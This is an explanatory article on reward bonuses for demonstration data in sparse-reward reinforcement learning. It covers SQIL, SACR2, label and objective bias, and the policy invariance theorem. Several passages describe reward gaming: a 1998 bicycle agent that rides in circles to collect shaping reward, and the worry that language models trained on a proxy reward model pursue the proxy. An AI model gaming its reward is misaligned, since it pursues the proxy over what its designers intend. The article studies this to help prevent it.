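# Reward bonuses for demonstration data in sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and how they can bias the learned policy

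## Sparse rewards, demonstrations and three kinds of bias

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. This works poorly when the agent is rewarded only for finishing a task, because an untrained agent hardly ever finishes one. A common remedy is to supply demonstrations, which are recorded attempts at the task by a person, a planner or another trained agent, and to give extra reward for steps that come from or resemble them. This demonstration bonus can greatly speed up learning, but it can also leave the agent copying the demonstrations when there is a better way to do the task.

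### A robot arm and a ball

*Learning from Demonstrations with SACR2* (Bujalance Martin, Chekroun and Moutarde, 2021) trained a simulated six-jointed robot arm to reach a ball. The ball appears at a random point within reach, and the arm always starts from the same nearly upright pose. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the arm reaches the ball or after 100 time steps. The arm earns 100 for reaching the ball and 0 otherwise, even for a near miss. A task reward like this, which is zero almost everywhere, is called sparse.

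A shaping reward is any reward added to speed up learning, such as one for moving a robot arm closer to its goal. Rewarding distance can mislead the agent, though. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, tried a simple distance reward on a task of pushing a plug into a socket. The agent quickly settled on a spot on the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening. A sparse reward that gives 100 for success and 0 otherwise is much harder to get wrong.

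At each step the agent observes a state. For the arm, the state is 22 numbers, of which 19 describe the arm (joint angles, joint speeds and gripper pose) and three give the ball's position. The agent then takes an action, which moves the arm into a new state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes that rule. One step of experience is called a transition and is written (s, a, r, s′), for the state, action, reward and next state.

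Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The total for an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, an arm that reaches the ball on its 20th action scores 100 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 83, while an arm that gets there on its 50th action scores about 61. Both arms complete the task, so only discounting makes the shorter route better.

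### Q-values and how an agent learns them

The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward to expect after taking that action and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the best achievable Q-values would need nothing else, since it could pick the highest-valued action every time. It has to estimate them, and the estimates rest on the Bellman equation, which ties each Q-value to the next one: the value of this step equals the reward now plus γ times the value of the following step. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm, turns the equation into an update:

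Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new target, and α sets the fraction of that difference that a single update removes. Because the target itself contains an estimate, each update carries information about a reward back only one step.

The update does not depend on who chose the action, so the transition could come from an older version of the policy, random actions or a human demonstrator. Learning from transitions that another policy produced is called off-policy learning, and it lets an agent learn directly from demonstrations. Off-policy algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on small random batches drawn from it. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes the usual buffer as a fixed-size queue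 in which new transitions overwrite the oldest.

A robot arm has a continuous range of actions, so the agent can't find the action with the highest Q-value by trying each one. Actor-critic methods instead use two neural networks. The critic estimates Q-values using Bellman targets, and the actor is trained to output actions with high estimated Q-values. Most of the experiments on demonstration bonuses build on the actor-critic algorithms DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) or SAC (Soft Actor-Critic). SAC also trains the actor to keep some randomness in its choice of actions, which helps exploration.

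### Why random exploration rarely finds the reward

Before the first success, every reward in the buffer is 0, so every Bellman target is γ times an uninformed guess at the next state's value. The agent therefore has no grounds for preferring one action to another.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) uses a toy problem, the Blind Cliffwalk, to show how rarely random exploration can find a sparse reward. The agent has to pass through n states in a row. In each state, one action moves it forward and the other ends the episode. The only reward is at the far end, so a random sequence of actions reaches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is one attempt in 1,024 for 10 states, about one in a million for 20, and roughly one in 10³⁰ for 100. Real tasks can have this structure too. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get past several ladders, a rope and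 a skull before the first reward. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that random play earns about one reward per half a million steps.

The arm's task is easier, because many different movements end at the ball and a wrong one seldom prevents success. If, for example, one random episode in 1,000 succeeded, the average wait for a first reward would be 1,000 episodes, or nearly 100,000 steps. More than a third of training runs would still have had no reward by that point (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37). The results of Bujalance Martin and colleagues seem to show this dependence on chance. Without demonstrations, plain SAC solved the reaching task in two runs out of four, and in those two it learned about as efficiently as their improved method.

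Sparse rewards are harder to learn from when the task has a bottleneck. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a block and hold it at a target in the air. Random actions almost never grasp a block, and the baseline without demonstrations never learned the task.

### How a stored demonstration spreads reward backwards

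Now put a single successful demonstration into the buffer. To keep the arithmetic short, let it have four steps with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 100. All Q-values start at 0, γ is 0.99, and α is 1, so that each update closes the whole gap. The algorithm replays the four transitions in order, first to last, again and again. The Q-values of the demonstrated actions then develop like this:

| After pass | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
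|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 98.0 | 99 | 100 |
| 4 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99 | 100 |

After four passes, the agent has learned values it can follow from the start of the demonstration to the ball. Replaying the steps from last to first would have taken only one pass. Schaul and colleagues found that a good replay order exponentially reduces the number of updates needed on the Cliffwalk, though their ideal order came from an oracle that no real agent has.

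The table also shows that an agent that saw the demonstration once and then discarded it would have learned only about the last step. Vecerik and colleagues therefore keep demonstrations in the buffer permanently. Each of their demonstrations contained exactly one rewarded transition, and they were surprised that a single demonstration was enough for the agent to learn to insert a clip in simulation.

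Distance weakens the signal. Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, skip the slow relay and write discounted returns straight into the Q-values of demonstrated steps. They point out that a reward of 1 at the end of a 100-step task is worth 0.37 at the start if γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.95 it is worth only 0.006, which can vanish in the noise of an untrained network. (They print an even smaller figure for 0.95, one that fits a γ of about 0.9.)

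They also note that a successful but suboptimal demonstration gives a lower bound on what is achievable. If a demonstration takes 50 steps to reach the ball and the best route takes 20, the agent learns from the demonstration that its starting position is worth 61. The true value is 83, which the agent has to discover for itself.

### Where demonstrations enter training

Putting demonstrations in the buffer is one of several ways to use them. The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) sorts their uses during online training into experience, regularisation, curriculum and reference. These correspond to the buffer, the loss function, the starting states and the reward, respectively.

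A designer can add a behaviour cloning loss to the quantity that training minimises (the loss function). This term penalises the actor for departing from demonstrated actions. A designer can also start episodes from demonstrated states that are closer to the reward. Salimans and Chen started their agent just before the end of one recorded game and moved the starting point back whenever the agent did well enough from there. On the cliff walk, this reduces the learning time from exponential to quadratic in the number of states. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 74,500 points, compared with the demonstration's 71,500. Researchers combine these methods freely, and Nair and colleagues used the buffer, the loss and the starting states together.

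A demonstration bonus changes the reward, and therefore what the Q-values estimate, whereas adding demonstrations to the buffer or starting episodes partway along them leaves the reward unchanged. The simplest bonuses are constants. SACR2, the method tested on the reaching arm, adds a fixed amount to the task reward for demonstrated steps. SQIL, an imitation method, drops the task reward and uses 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for all others.

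### Three kinds of bias

The claim that demonstrations "bias" an agent can refer to any of three faults, which have different causes and need different fixes. We call them objective bias, finite-training bias and label bias.

Objective bias means that the added reward changes which policy is optimal. Suppose the 50-step demonstration competes with a 20-step direct route that no demonstration covers. Under the task reward alone, the direct route has a discounted return of 83, compared with 61 for the demonstrated route. A bonus of 1 on each of the 49 demonstrated steps before the last adds about 39 after discounting. This raises the demonstrated route's return to 100 and makes it the better choice under the modified reward. Any bonus above roughly 0.55 per step has the same effect. More training, if anything, makes the problem worse, because a better optimiser finds the longer route more reliably.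 Bujalance and Moutarde (2023), in *Reward Relabelling for combined Reinforcement and Imitation Learning on sparse-reward tasks*, acknowledge that their own bonus "might change the optimal policy". It covers a set number of steps before success, so it favours routes that are at least that long.

This also connects the subject to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) writes the task reward as R and the added reward as F. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers judge it on R. The standard example of what can go wrong is a 1998 agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received shaping reward for progress and learned to ride in circles collecting that reward. Language models raise the same worry when developers train them on a reward model fitted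 to human preferences, because that model is only a proxy for what people want. Nobody can write down the intended goal and compare it with the reward model, whereas the designer of the arm task knows both rewards exactly and can calculate the bonus at which the best policy changes.

Finite-training bias arises even when the best policy is unchanged, either because the demonstrations are only stored in the buffer or because the bonus meets the conditions of the policy invariance theorem. The direct route is still worth 83, but the critic has learned values of 61 and up along the demonstrated route and no comparable values elsewhere, so the agent follows the demonstration. It will find the direct route only if it explores that way often enough. Q-learning with a table of Q-values and unlimited exploration would eventually learn to take the direct route, but a real training run may stop before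 then.

Basiri Azad and Boedecker observe that initialising Q-values from demonstrations makes a policy more likely to stay close to the demonstrations. They count this as a benefit, which it is when the demonstrations are good. This tendency doesn't always prevent an agent from improving on the demonstrations. Vecerik and colleagues' agents usually learned to insert the object in a quarter to half of the steps the demonstrations took.

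Objective bias and finite-training bias can both make an agent rely too much on demonstrations, so that it stays close to the demonstrated behaviour even when a different policy would earn more task reward. Observing this behaviour in the trained agent is not enough to identify which bias caused it. Training for longer with plenty of exploration might distinguish them, because it should gradually remove finite-training bias but not objective bias.

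Label bias is a fault in the data, in which the same behaviour is stored with different rewards. Suppose demonstrated steps carry a bonus of 5, and the agent learns to make the same movement in the same state. Its own transition goes into the buffer with a reward of 0. Because the critic minimises squared error, it fits roughly the average reward across the sampled copies. If a tenth of those copies come from demonstrations, the average is 0.5, down from 5 early in training, before the agent could reproduce the step. So the apparent reward for imitation falls as the agent gets better at imitating, and the Q-values match neither the task reward nor any fixed bonus.

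*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) describes this decay in its own method. The method limits the decay by drawing half of every batch from the demonstrations, which keeps the effective reward for imitation at or above one half in the default setting. The paper reports no loss of performance as long as training stops once the critic's error has converged.

When Bujalance Martin and colleagues gave the bonus to demonstrations but not to the agent's own successes, learning started fast and then became unstable. They say the inconsistent rewards were probably the cause, and their evidence is learning curves averaged over four runs. Larger bonuses made the instability worse, which fits this explanation because they widen the gap between the rewards for demonstrations and for the agent's own successes.

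## Fixed bonuses for demonstrated transitions

The constant bonuses in SQIL and SACR2 take a few lines of code and don't require a measure of similarity between movements. But the critic also trains on the agent's own transitions, and the bonus's effective size depends largely on the rewards given to those transitions.

### SQIL: 1 for the demonstrator, 0 for the agent

SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) is meant for cases where demonstrations and an environment to practise in are available, but a task reward is not. Reddy and colleagues made three changes to an ordinary off-policy algorithm. They fill the buffer with demonstrations and give each demonstrated transition a reward of 1. They give every transition the agent collects afterwards a reward of 0, even if the agent did exactly what the demonstrator would have done. They draw half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half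 from the agent's experience.

The underlying algorithm is soft Q-learning. Instead of always taking the action with the highest Q-value, the agent picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The value of a state becomes V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions, which works as a smoothed maximum. For a set of transitions D and a fixed reward r, the squared Bellman error is

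δ²(D, r) = average over D of [ Q(s, a) − (r + γV(s′)) ]²

and SQIL minimises

δ²(demonstrations, 1) + λ δ²(agent's transitions, 0)

where λ sets the weight of the agent's data and is 1 by default. For continuous actions, such as joint speeds, SAC takes the place of soft Q-learning and the labels stay the same.

An agent that strays from the demonstrations gets a reward of 0 for each step it takes there. But an action that leads back to a demonstrated state still has a high Q-value, because the Bellman update passes that state's value back one step. Behaviour cloning alone uses no reward, so it provides no such incentive to return. Reddy and colleagues tested the difference in a car-racing game by starting the car sideways to the track, which no demonstration had done. The cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45. SQIL's agent made a tight turn back onto the road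 and scored 375, against 480 for the expert. With the usual start, the two methods scored about the same (698 and 704).

SQIL's performance depends heavily on the zero-reward transitions. In a lunar-landing game, again with unfamiliar starting positions, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time. Without the agent's own data (λ = 0), success fell to 12%, close to behaviour cloning's 7%. Replacing the agent's own data with data from random actions gave 47%. A reward of zero may be wrong for the agent's good moves, but the critic can still learn from these transitions where actions lead.

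### Where the reward of 1 comes from

The method has a formal link to behaviour cloning. Under the soft policy, the log-probability of a demonstrated action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so behaviour cloning minimises the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the demonstrations. This leaves the Q-values arbitrary everywhere else. Regularised behaviour cloning constrains them by penalising the square of the reward they imply, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), on both demonstrated and agent transitions. The penalty pushes implied rewards towards zero except where higher rewards help fit the demonstrations.

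For one demonstrated transition, with V′ for the value of the next state and λ now for the weight of the penalty on demonstrations, completing the square gives

λ[Q − γV′]² − Q + V = λ[Q − γV′ − 1/(2λ)]² + V − γV′ − 1/(4λ)

The squared term on the right is an ordinary Bellman error with a reward of 1/(2λ), which is 1 when λ is ½. This constant reward appears even though nobody added one. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. If γ is 1, the V − γV′ terms cancel along the demonstration, leaving only the value of the starting state. Regularised behaviour cloning is therefore SQIL plus a penalty on that starting value.

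In practice, the two methods perform differently. In the lunar-landing test with unfamiliar starting states, the regularised version succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 89% for SQIL. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the extra penalty caused the gap.

The derivation also shows that SQIL's loss has no term that depends on the task. The loss therefore doesn't favour the 20-step route to the ball over the demonstrated 50-step one, and every step along the shorter route gets a reward of 0. Bujalance Martin and colleagues point out that SQIL's labels discourage the agent from entering undemonstrated states, which is harmful if those states lead to success.

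### SACR2 keeps the task reward

Their own method, SACR2, adds the demonstration bonus to the task reward. In the algorithm below, R is the sparse reward, b is the bonus and N is the average demonstration length.

1. Load the demonstrations into the buffer. The final transition of each one keeps R, and every other transition gets b.
2. Draw a batch and do one SAC update.
3. If no collected episode is waiting, run the current policy for a whole episode. If it succeeds, change the reward on the last N − 1 transitions before the final one from 0 to b.
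4. Move one transition from that episode into the buffer and go back to step 2.

Changing a stored reward, as in step 3, is called reward relabelling. The algorithm has to wait for the episode to end because nobody knows until then whether it will succeed. This limits the method to episodic tasks, preferably with short episodes.

Bujalance Martin and colleagues found by experiment that a bonus of b ≈ R/(N − 1) works well. With a task reward R of 100 and demonstrations of 21 steps, b is 5, and the 20 bonuses add up to another 100. A demonstration is then worth twice as much as a successful episode without bonuses. Discounting makes the bonuses worth more than the task reward, because they arrive earlier. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses are worth 91 at the start of the demonstration, and the task reward is worth 82.

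The bonus also avoids the slow propagation of reward from the last step back to the first. In the earlier four-step example, a bonus of 33 on the three steps before success gives all of them a positive value after one pass instead of four.

The limit of N − 1 steps keeps the method from rewarding aimless movement that happened to precede success. If the arm wanders for 59 steps and then takes 21 more to reach the ball, only the 20 steps before the final one get the bonus. In the later version, STIR2, Bujalance and Moutarde replace N − 1 with an adjustable window, usually 10 steps, and apply it to the demonstrations as well. They add that giving every step the bonus would make the total reward vary greatly between episodes.

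### How large the bonus really is

A reward function usually takes a state, an action and perhaps the next state, and returns a number. The labels in SQIL also depend on who produced the transition, as do those in SACR2 if the designer leaves out the relabelling. This dependence causes label bias, whose effect on the bonus can be calculated.

Suppose that, among the sampled copies of some transition, a share p comes from demonstrations and carries b, while the rest comes from the agent and carries 0. Both kinds lead to the same next state, with discounted value v. The critic minimises

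p(Q − b − v)² + (1 − p)(Q − v)²

and setting the derivative to zero gives Q = v + pb. The critic therefore learns as if the reward for this step were pb, which can be called the effective bonus.

The share p depends on how training draws its batches and on how often each party makes the movement. Let f be the fraction of each batch that comes from demonstrations, and let x be how common the transition is in the agent's data relative to the demonstrations. Then p = f / (f + (1 − f)x). For a nominal bonus of 5, the effective bonus is:

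| How common the step is in the agent's data (x) | Half of each batch from demonstrations | A tenth of each batch from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Never occurs (0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A tenth as common | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Half as common | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Equally common | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Twice as common | 1.7 | 0.3 |

SQIL draws 50% of each batch from demonstrations. In SACR2's experiments, demonstrations made up 10% of the buffer but about 11% of each batch, because sampling favoured transitions with large errors. At this lower share, the bonus has already lost almost half its value by the time the agent makes the demonstrated movement a tenth as often as the demonstrator did.

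In SQIL's notation, the effective reward is 1/(1 + λx). Once the agent's data match the demonstrations, x is 1 and the reward is 1/(1 + λ), which at the default λ = 1 is the floor of one half mentioned earlier. The average reward over the demonstrations stays above this floor, but the reward for a single transition can fall below it. If the agent makes a movement twice as often as the demonstrator did, x is 2 and the reward for that movement drops to a third. Old exploration data slow the decay for as long as they stay in the buffer, because they dilute the agent's imitations.

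The floor also depends on the fixed split. *IL-SOAR* (2025), which uses SQIL as a baseline, describes SQIL as sampling from a single mixed buffer that initially holds the expert's trajectories. If such a buffer held 64 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and training sampled it uniformly, demonstrated transitions would make up about half the samples after 64,000 steps of practice and about 6% after a million.

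For a pure imitator, some decay is what the theory asks for. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse a family of methods that learn Q-values directly from demonstrations. Write d_E for how often the expert visits a state and takes an action there, and d_π for the same frequency under the agent's policy. The best reward for making the two match is then proportional to

(d_E − d_π) / (d_E + d_π)

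Suppose expert transitions are labelled +1, agent transitions are labelled −1, and half of the data comes from each. The average reward for a transition is then positive if the agent makes it less often than the expert, negative if the agent makes it more often, and zero if the frequencies match. SQIL's labels of 1 and 0 halve this reward and add one half, so it equals one half when the frequencies match. The added constant makes no difference if all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, a positive reward on every step favours longer episodes.

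When the agent also has a task to do, the balance between the bonus and R changes during training without anyone having chosen it. In the example of the 50-step and 20-step routes, SACR2's rule sets b at about 2, so the effective bonus starts well above the threshold of roughly 0.55 and the 50-step route has the higher return. Once the agent can reproduce the demonstration and a tenth of the batch is demonstrated, the effective bonus is 0.2, and the 20-step route has the higher return.

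One response is to make the labels less contradictory. Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane (2024), in *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*, argue that SQIL's zero rewards for expert-like behaviour can act as noise. They train a classifier to output the probability D that a transition came from the expert, and use D/2 + ½ as the reward for demonstrated transitions and D/2 for the agent's own. For identical transitions, the gap between the labels shrinks from 1 to ½. But a perfectly trained classifier would output D = p, the true probability that the transition came from the expert, and the average label would be p, as in SQIL. So any gain has to come from steadier training or from how the classifier generalises to similar movements.

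Their results fit that reading fairly well, since the large gains came when demonstrations were scarce. On a simulated running robot with eight demonstrations, the modified method scored 4,515 and SQIL scored 1,874. With 32 demonstrations, the modified method scored 4,714 and SQIL scored 4,637. Both methods failed with only two demonstrations.

### Why relabelling helps, and what it costs

SACR2's answer is to pay the agent for its own successes. Let w be the share of the agent's copies of a transition that received b because success followed within the window. The effective bonus becomes

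b[p + (1 − p)w]

When b is 5 and p is 0.1, the average bonus is 0.5 if no copies get the bonus, 2.75 if half do, and 5 if all do. With relabelling, an agent that learns to repeat the demonstration successfully therefore keeps the full bonus instead of losing nine-tenths of it.

The labels still don't form a proper reward function, because the same transition earns b in an episode that succeeds soon afterwards and 0 in one that fails. Halfway through training, the labels on a single transition can be more mixed than they would be without relabelling. But the differences now depend on how the episode turned out rather than on whether the demonstrator or the agent made the transition, which is irrelevant to its worth. For the agent's own data, the average label is b times the fraction of visits that led to success within the window, which is useful information about the transition. As the success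 rate approaches 100%, the disagreement disappears, provided the successes are short enough to fit in the window.

This helps to explain why training with relabelling was steadier, but restoring the full bonus also means it can again change which route is best. In the example with b at about 2, the 50-step route is now worth about 140 and the 20-step route 118, even though the shorter route also collects bonuses. Relabelling reduces label bias but leaves objective bias in place, which is one reason Bujalance and Moutarde later made the bonus fade out.

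Chen and Lin (2020), in *Self-Imitation Learning for Robot Tasks with Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, applied SQIL's labels to the agent's own best episodes instead of to demonstrations. Their method stores every episode in a large buffer with reward 0 and stores the highest-scoring ones again in a smaller buffer with reward 1, so the transitions in those episodes deliberately have both labels. Half of each batch comes from each buffer.

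This can still work because training draws the copy with reward 1 more often than the other copy. The large buffer holds a million transitions and the small one 50,000, so the ratio is twenty to one when both are full. By the effective-bonus calculation, a one-off good transition then has an effective reward of 20/21, or about 0.95. That reward falls only as the agent fills the large buffer with similar behaviour.

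Chen and Lin also tried making the small buffer as big as the large one. On a simulated humanoid walking task, this lowered the final score from over 7,000 to about 5,000. They blame poor early episodes that stayed among the "good" ones. Two buffers of equal size would both hold nearly everything for the first million steps, so the labels for almost every transition would average one half and would hardly separate good episodes from bad. With sensible buffer sizes, their agent learned all five simulated tasks from a single score at the end of each episode, while plain SAC learned nothing in two million steps. SQIL, given expert data, learned quickly but hardly ever beat the expert.

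### Paying for being near a demonstrated state

A designer can avoid reward labels that depend on the source of the data by rewarding closeness to a demonstration, whether the demonstrator or the agent achieves it. Closeness is hard to measure, especially when the agent sees only camera images. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a dot placed at three positions in a U-shaped maze, a, b and c, where c is four times as far from a as b is. Comparing the images pixel by pixel puts b and c at nearly the same distance from a. Using a standard image-compression network is worse, putting b almost twelve times as far from a as c is.

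Zhao and colleagues therefore train the compression network together with a model that predicts how each action changes the compressed image. States a few actions apart then tend to end up near each other. In the maze, this measure puts b about half as far away as c, which is still inaccurate but in the right order.

After each step, the algorithm finds the demonstrated image nearest to the agent's new one. The two match if the distance between them is below the average distance between consecutive images in the demonstrations, which is roughly one step's worth of movement. If they match and the task isn't finished, the algorithm adds α^k to the reward, where k is the number of steps the demonstration still needed from that point and α is a number below 1. The bonus is therefore larger for states near the goal than for states near the start.

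A bonus of this kind can reward the agent for staying near demonstrated states instead of finishing the task. If the agent received 1 on every step it spent near a demonstrated state, then at a γ of 0.99 staying there forever would be worth 100, as much as an immediate success. Zhao and colleagues prevent this with a per-step penalty at least as large as the biggest bonus. On their real robot, finishing earns a reward of 100 and every other step incurs a penalty of 1, so the bonus can at most cancel the penalty. Steps near the demonstrations are still penalised less than steps elsewhere, though, so the agent is still drawn towards the demonstrated route.

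Identical transitions now get identical rewards at any given moment, regardless of who produced them. The rewards can still shift as new data change the compression network and the threshold. Zhao and colleagues also list as a limitation that their method can't identify which states cause success, so it gives the same bonus to a crucial grasp and an idle pause at the same distance from the end.

In tests on four simulated tasks, with 5 to 20 demonstrations each, the method learned faster than three competing methods. Removing parts of it showed that the bonus slowed learning slightly at the very beginning but made the biggest difference on the hardest task, moving a soda can, which takes around 100 steps. A real arm learned to open a drawer from five demonstrations in about two and a half hours. That time is for the whole system, which also samples demonstrations more often and caps the Q-values.

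### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use SQIL's labels. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) builds a variant of SQIL on soft actor-critic and trains it on AntMaze and HumanoidMaze, where simulated legged robots navigate a maze. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) includes SQIL as a baseline for offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed dataset. The number of transitions with reward 0 doesn't grow there as the agent improves, so the effective reward doesn't change.

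*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the nearest-neighbour idea to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. It starts with a model trained on one demonstration per task, then trains it further on its own attempts. It represents each attempt as a point in the compressed space of a video model and groups the successful attempts into clusters. Successful attempts receive a reward of 1, while failed attempts receive a reward between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer they are to the nearest cluster.

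The reference points here are the model's own successes, so they can move away from the original demonstrations as the model improves. No failure can score higher than a success, however closely it resembles one. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. Competing systems that use only success or failure as the reward reached 96.9% and 98.0%. The systems didn't all start from the same model, so the small difference in their success rates is weak evidence for the nearness reward itself.

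*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) also uses labels that depend on who acted, but without a reward bonus. It trains humanoid robots for shop work on their own experience and human corrections. A value function estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, and the top 40% of the data by this estimate gets a positive label. Human corrections get a positive label regardless of the estimate, a rule taken from an earlier method, RECAP. The label is added to the robot's written instruction as "Advantage=True" or "Advantage=False", and is always "True" at run time.

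The label is an input to the policy, not a reward, so no critic averages it away as the robot gets better at copying the corrections. This avoids the decay seen in SQIL. It also means a clumsy correction gets the same positive label as a skilful one, even when the value function rates the clumsy one poorly.

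## When a bonus changes the best policy

Long before SQIL and SACR2, designers knew that a well-meant bonus can pull an agent away from its task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained the bicycle agent mentioned earlier. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards its goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres instead of heading for the goal, because it earned reward on part of each circle and received no penalty on the rest.

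Klassen (2016), in a presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right. A move right now gives 2 and a move left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. Without discounting, delaying the goal doesn't reduce its value, so the agent always does better by going back and forth once more. Subtracting 3 for every move to the left fixes this, because going back and forth then gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

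### The policy invariance theorem

The same cure works in general. Assign a number Φ(s) to every state s. This assignment is called a potential function, and in Klassen's example it gives the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9. A shaping reward is potential-based if it equals the discounted change in potential from one state to the next:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding such an F to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the values of Φ. This property is called policy invariance.

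The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards over one episode, which passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, where γ multiplies −Φ(s₁). Every other intermediate potential cancels in the same way, like the sections of a folding telescope, and only the two ends remain:

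total shaping reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not control its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. In a random environment, the identity holds for each possible episode and therefore for the average.

If the potentials along a four-step route to the ball are 20, 40, 60 and 80, then 0 at the end, the shaping rewards with γ = 0.99 are 19.6, 19.4, 19.2 and −80. Their discounted sum is −20, which matches −Φ(s₀). The −80 on the last step more than cancels the earlier bonuses and reduces the agent's reward for that step from 100 to 20.

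The theorem also has a form in Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for R gives the Bellman equation for R + F, so the new Q-values are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays best. Klassen notes that this shift applies to the Q-values of any policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 3 short of the optimum under R + F therefore falls 3 short under R too. This matters because training rarely ends at exactly the best policy.

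The ideal potential would be the best achievable value of each state. In each state, the best action would then have a Q-value of 0 and all others would be negative, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. These values are unknown before training, but a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves still needed by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. They report that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time.

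Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another explanation of why the theorem holds. An agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent that receives none but starts with Q-values set to the potential. The shaping therefore acts like a choice of initial Q-values, which further learning can overwrite. A misleading potential can still bias the learned policy if training stops before the agent corrects those values.

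### What the end of an episode requires

The cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on where the episode ends and therefore on what the agent does. If episodes never end and γ is below 1, this term goes to zero for any bounded potential. In Klassen's example, the goal's potential of 9 is harmless because there is only one goal and no discounting, so every completed episode has the same 9 left over. Real training episodes usually end in many different states, after different numbers of steps.

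*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping changes the best policy. An agent chooses between two goals, each of which ends the episode. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With shaping, the first goal is worth 1,000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ. At γ = 0.99, these values are 990 and about 110, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

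Grześ solves this problem by setting Φ to 0 in whatever state an episode ends. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to 0 instead, but that doesn't solve the problem. The potentials of the states just before the two goals could differ by just as much, and the error would only move back one step.

Time limits are easy to overlook. The reaching arm's episodes stop after 100 steps, and the arm's pose at that moment counts as a final state. If the designer leaves its potential at 80 because the gripper is close to the ball, the leftover term is 80 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 29. A last-step lunge with a 50% chance of success is worth about 18, so if a failed lunge would leave the arm somewhere with a potential of 0, the agent does better to hover near the ball until time runs out. If Φ is set to 0 for the final pose, hovering gains nothing. The same pose can keep its potential of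 80 in episodes that pass through it and continue.

A non-zero final potential can be harmless if it agrees with the task reward. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to pick input features for a classifier, one at a time, and rewards it at the end with a score for the classifier's robustness. It uses the same score as the potential. After the cancellation, the bonuses add up to a second copy of the task reward minus a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best.

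### The converse, and how far it reaches

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of shaping reward has this guarantee. For any states, actions and γ, and any F that is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities (which determine where each action leads) and a task reward R for which every policy that is best under R + F is suboptimal under R.

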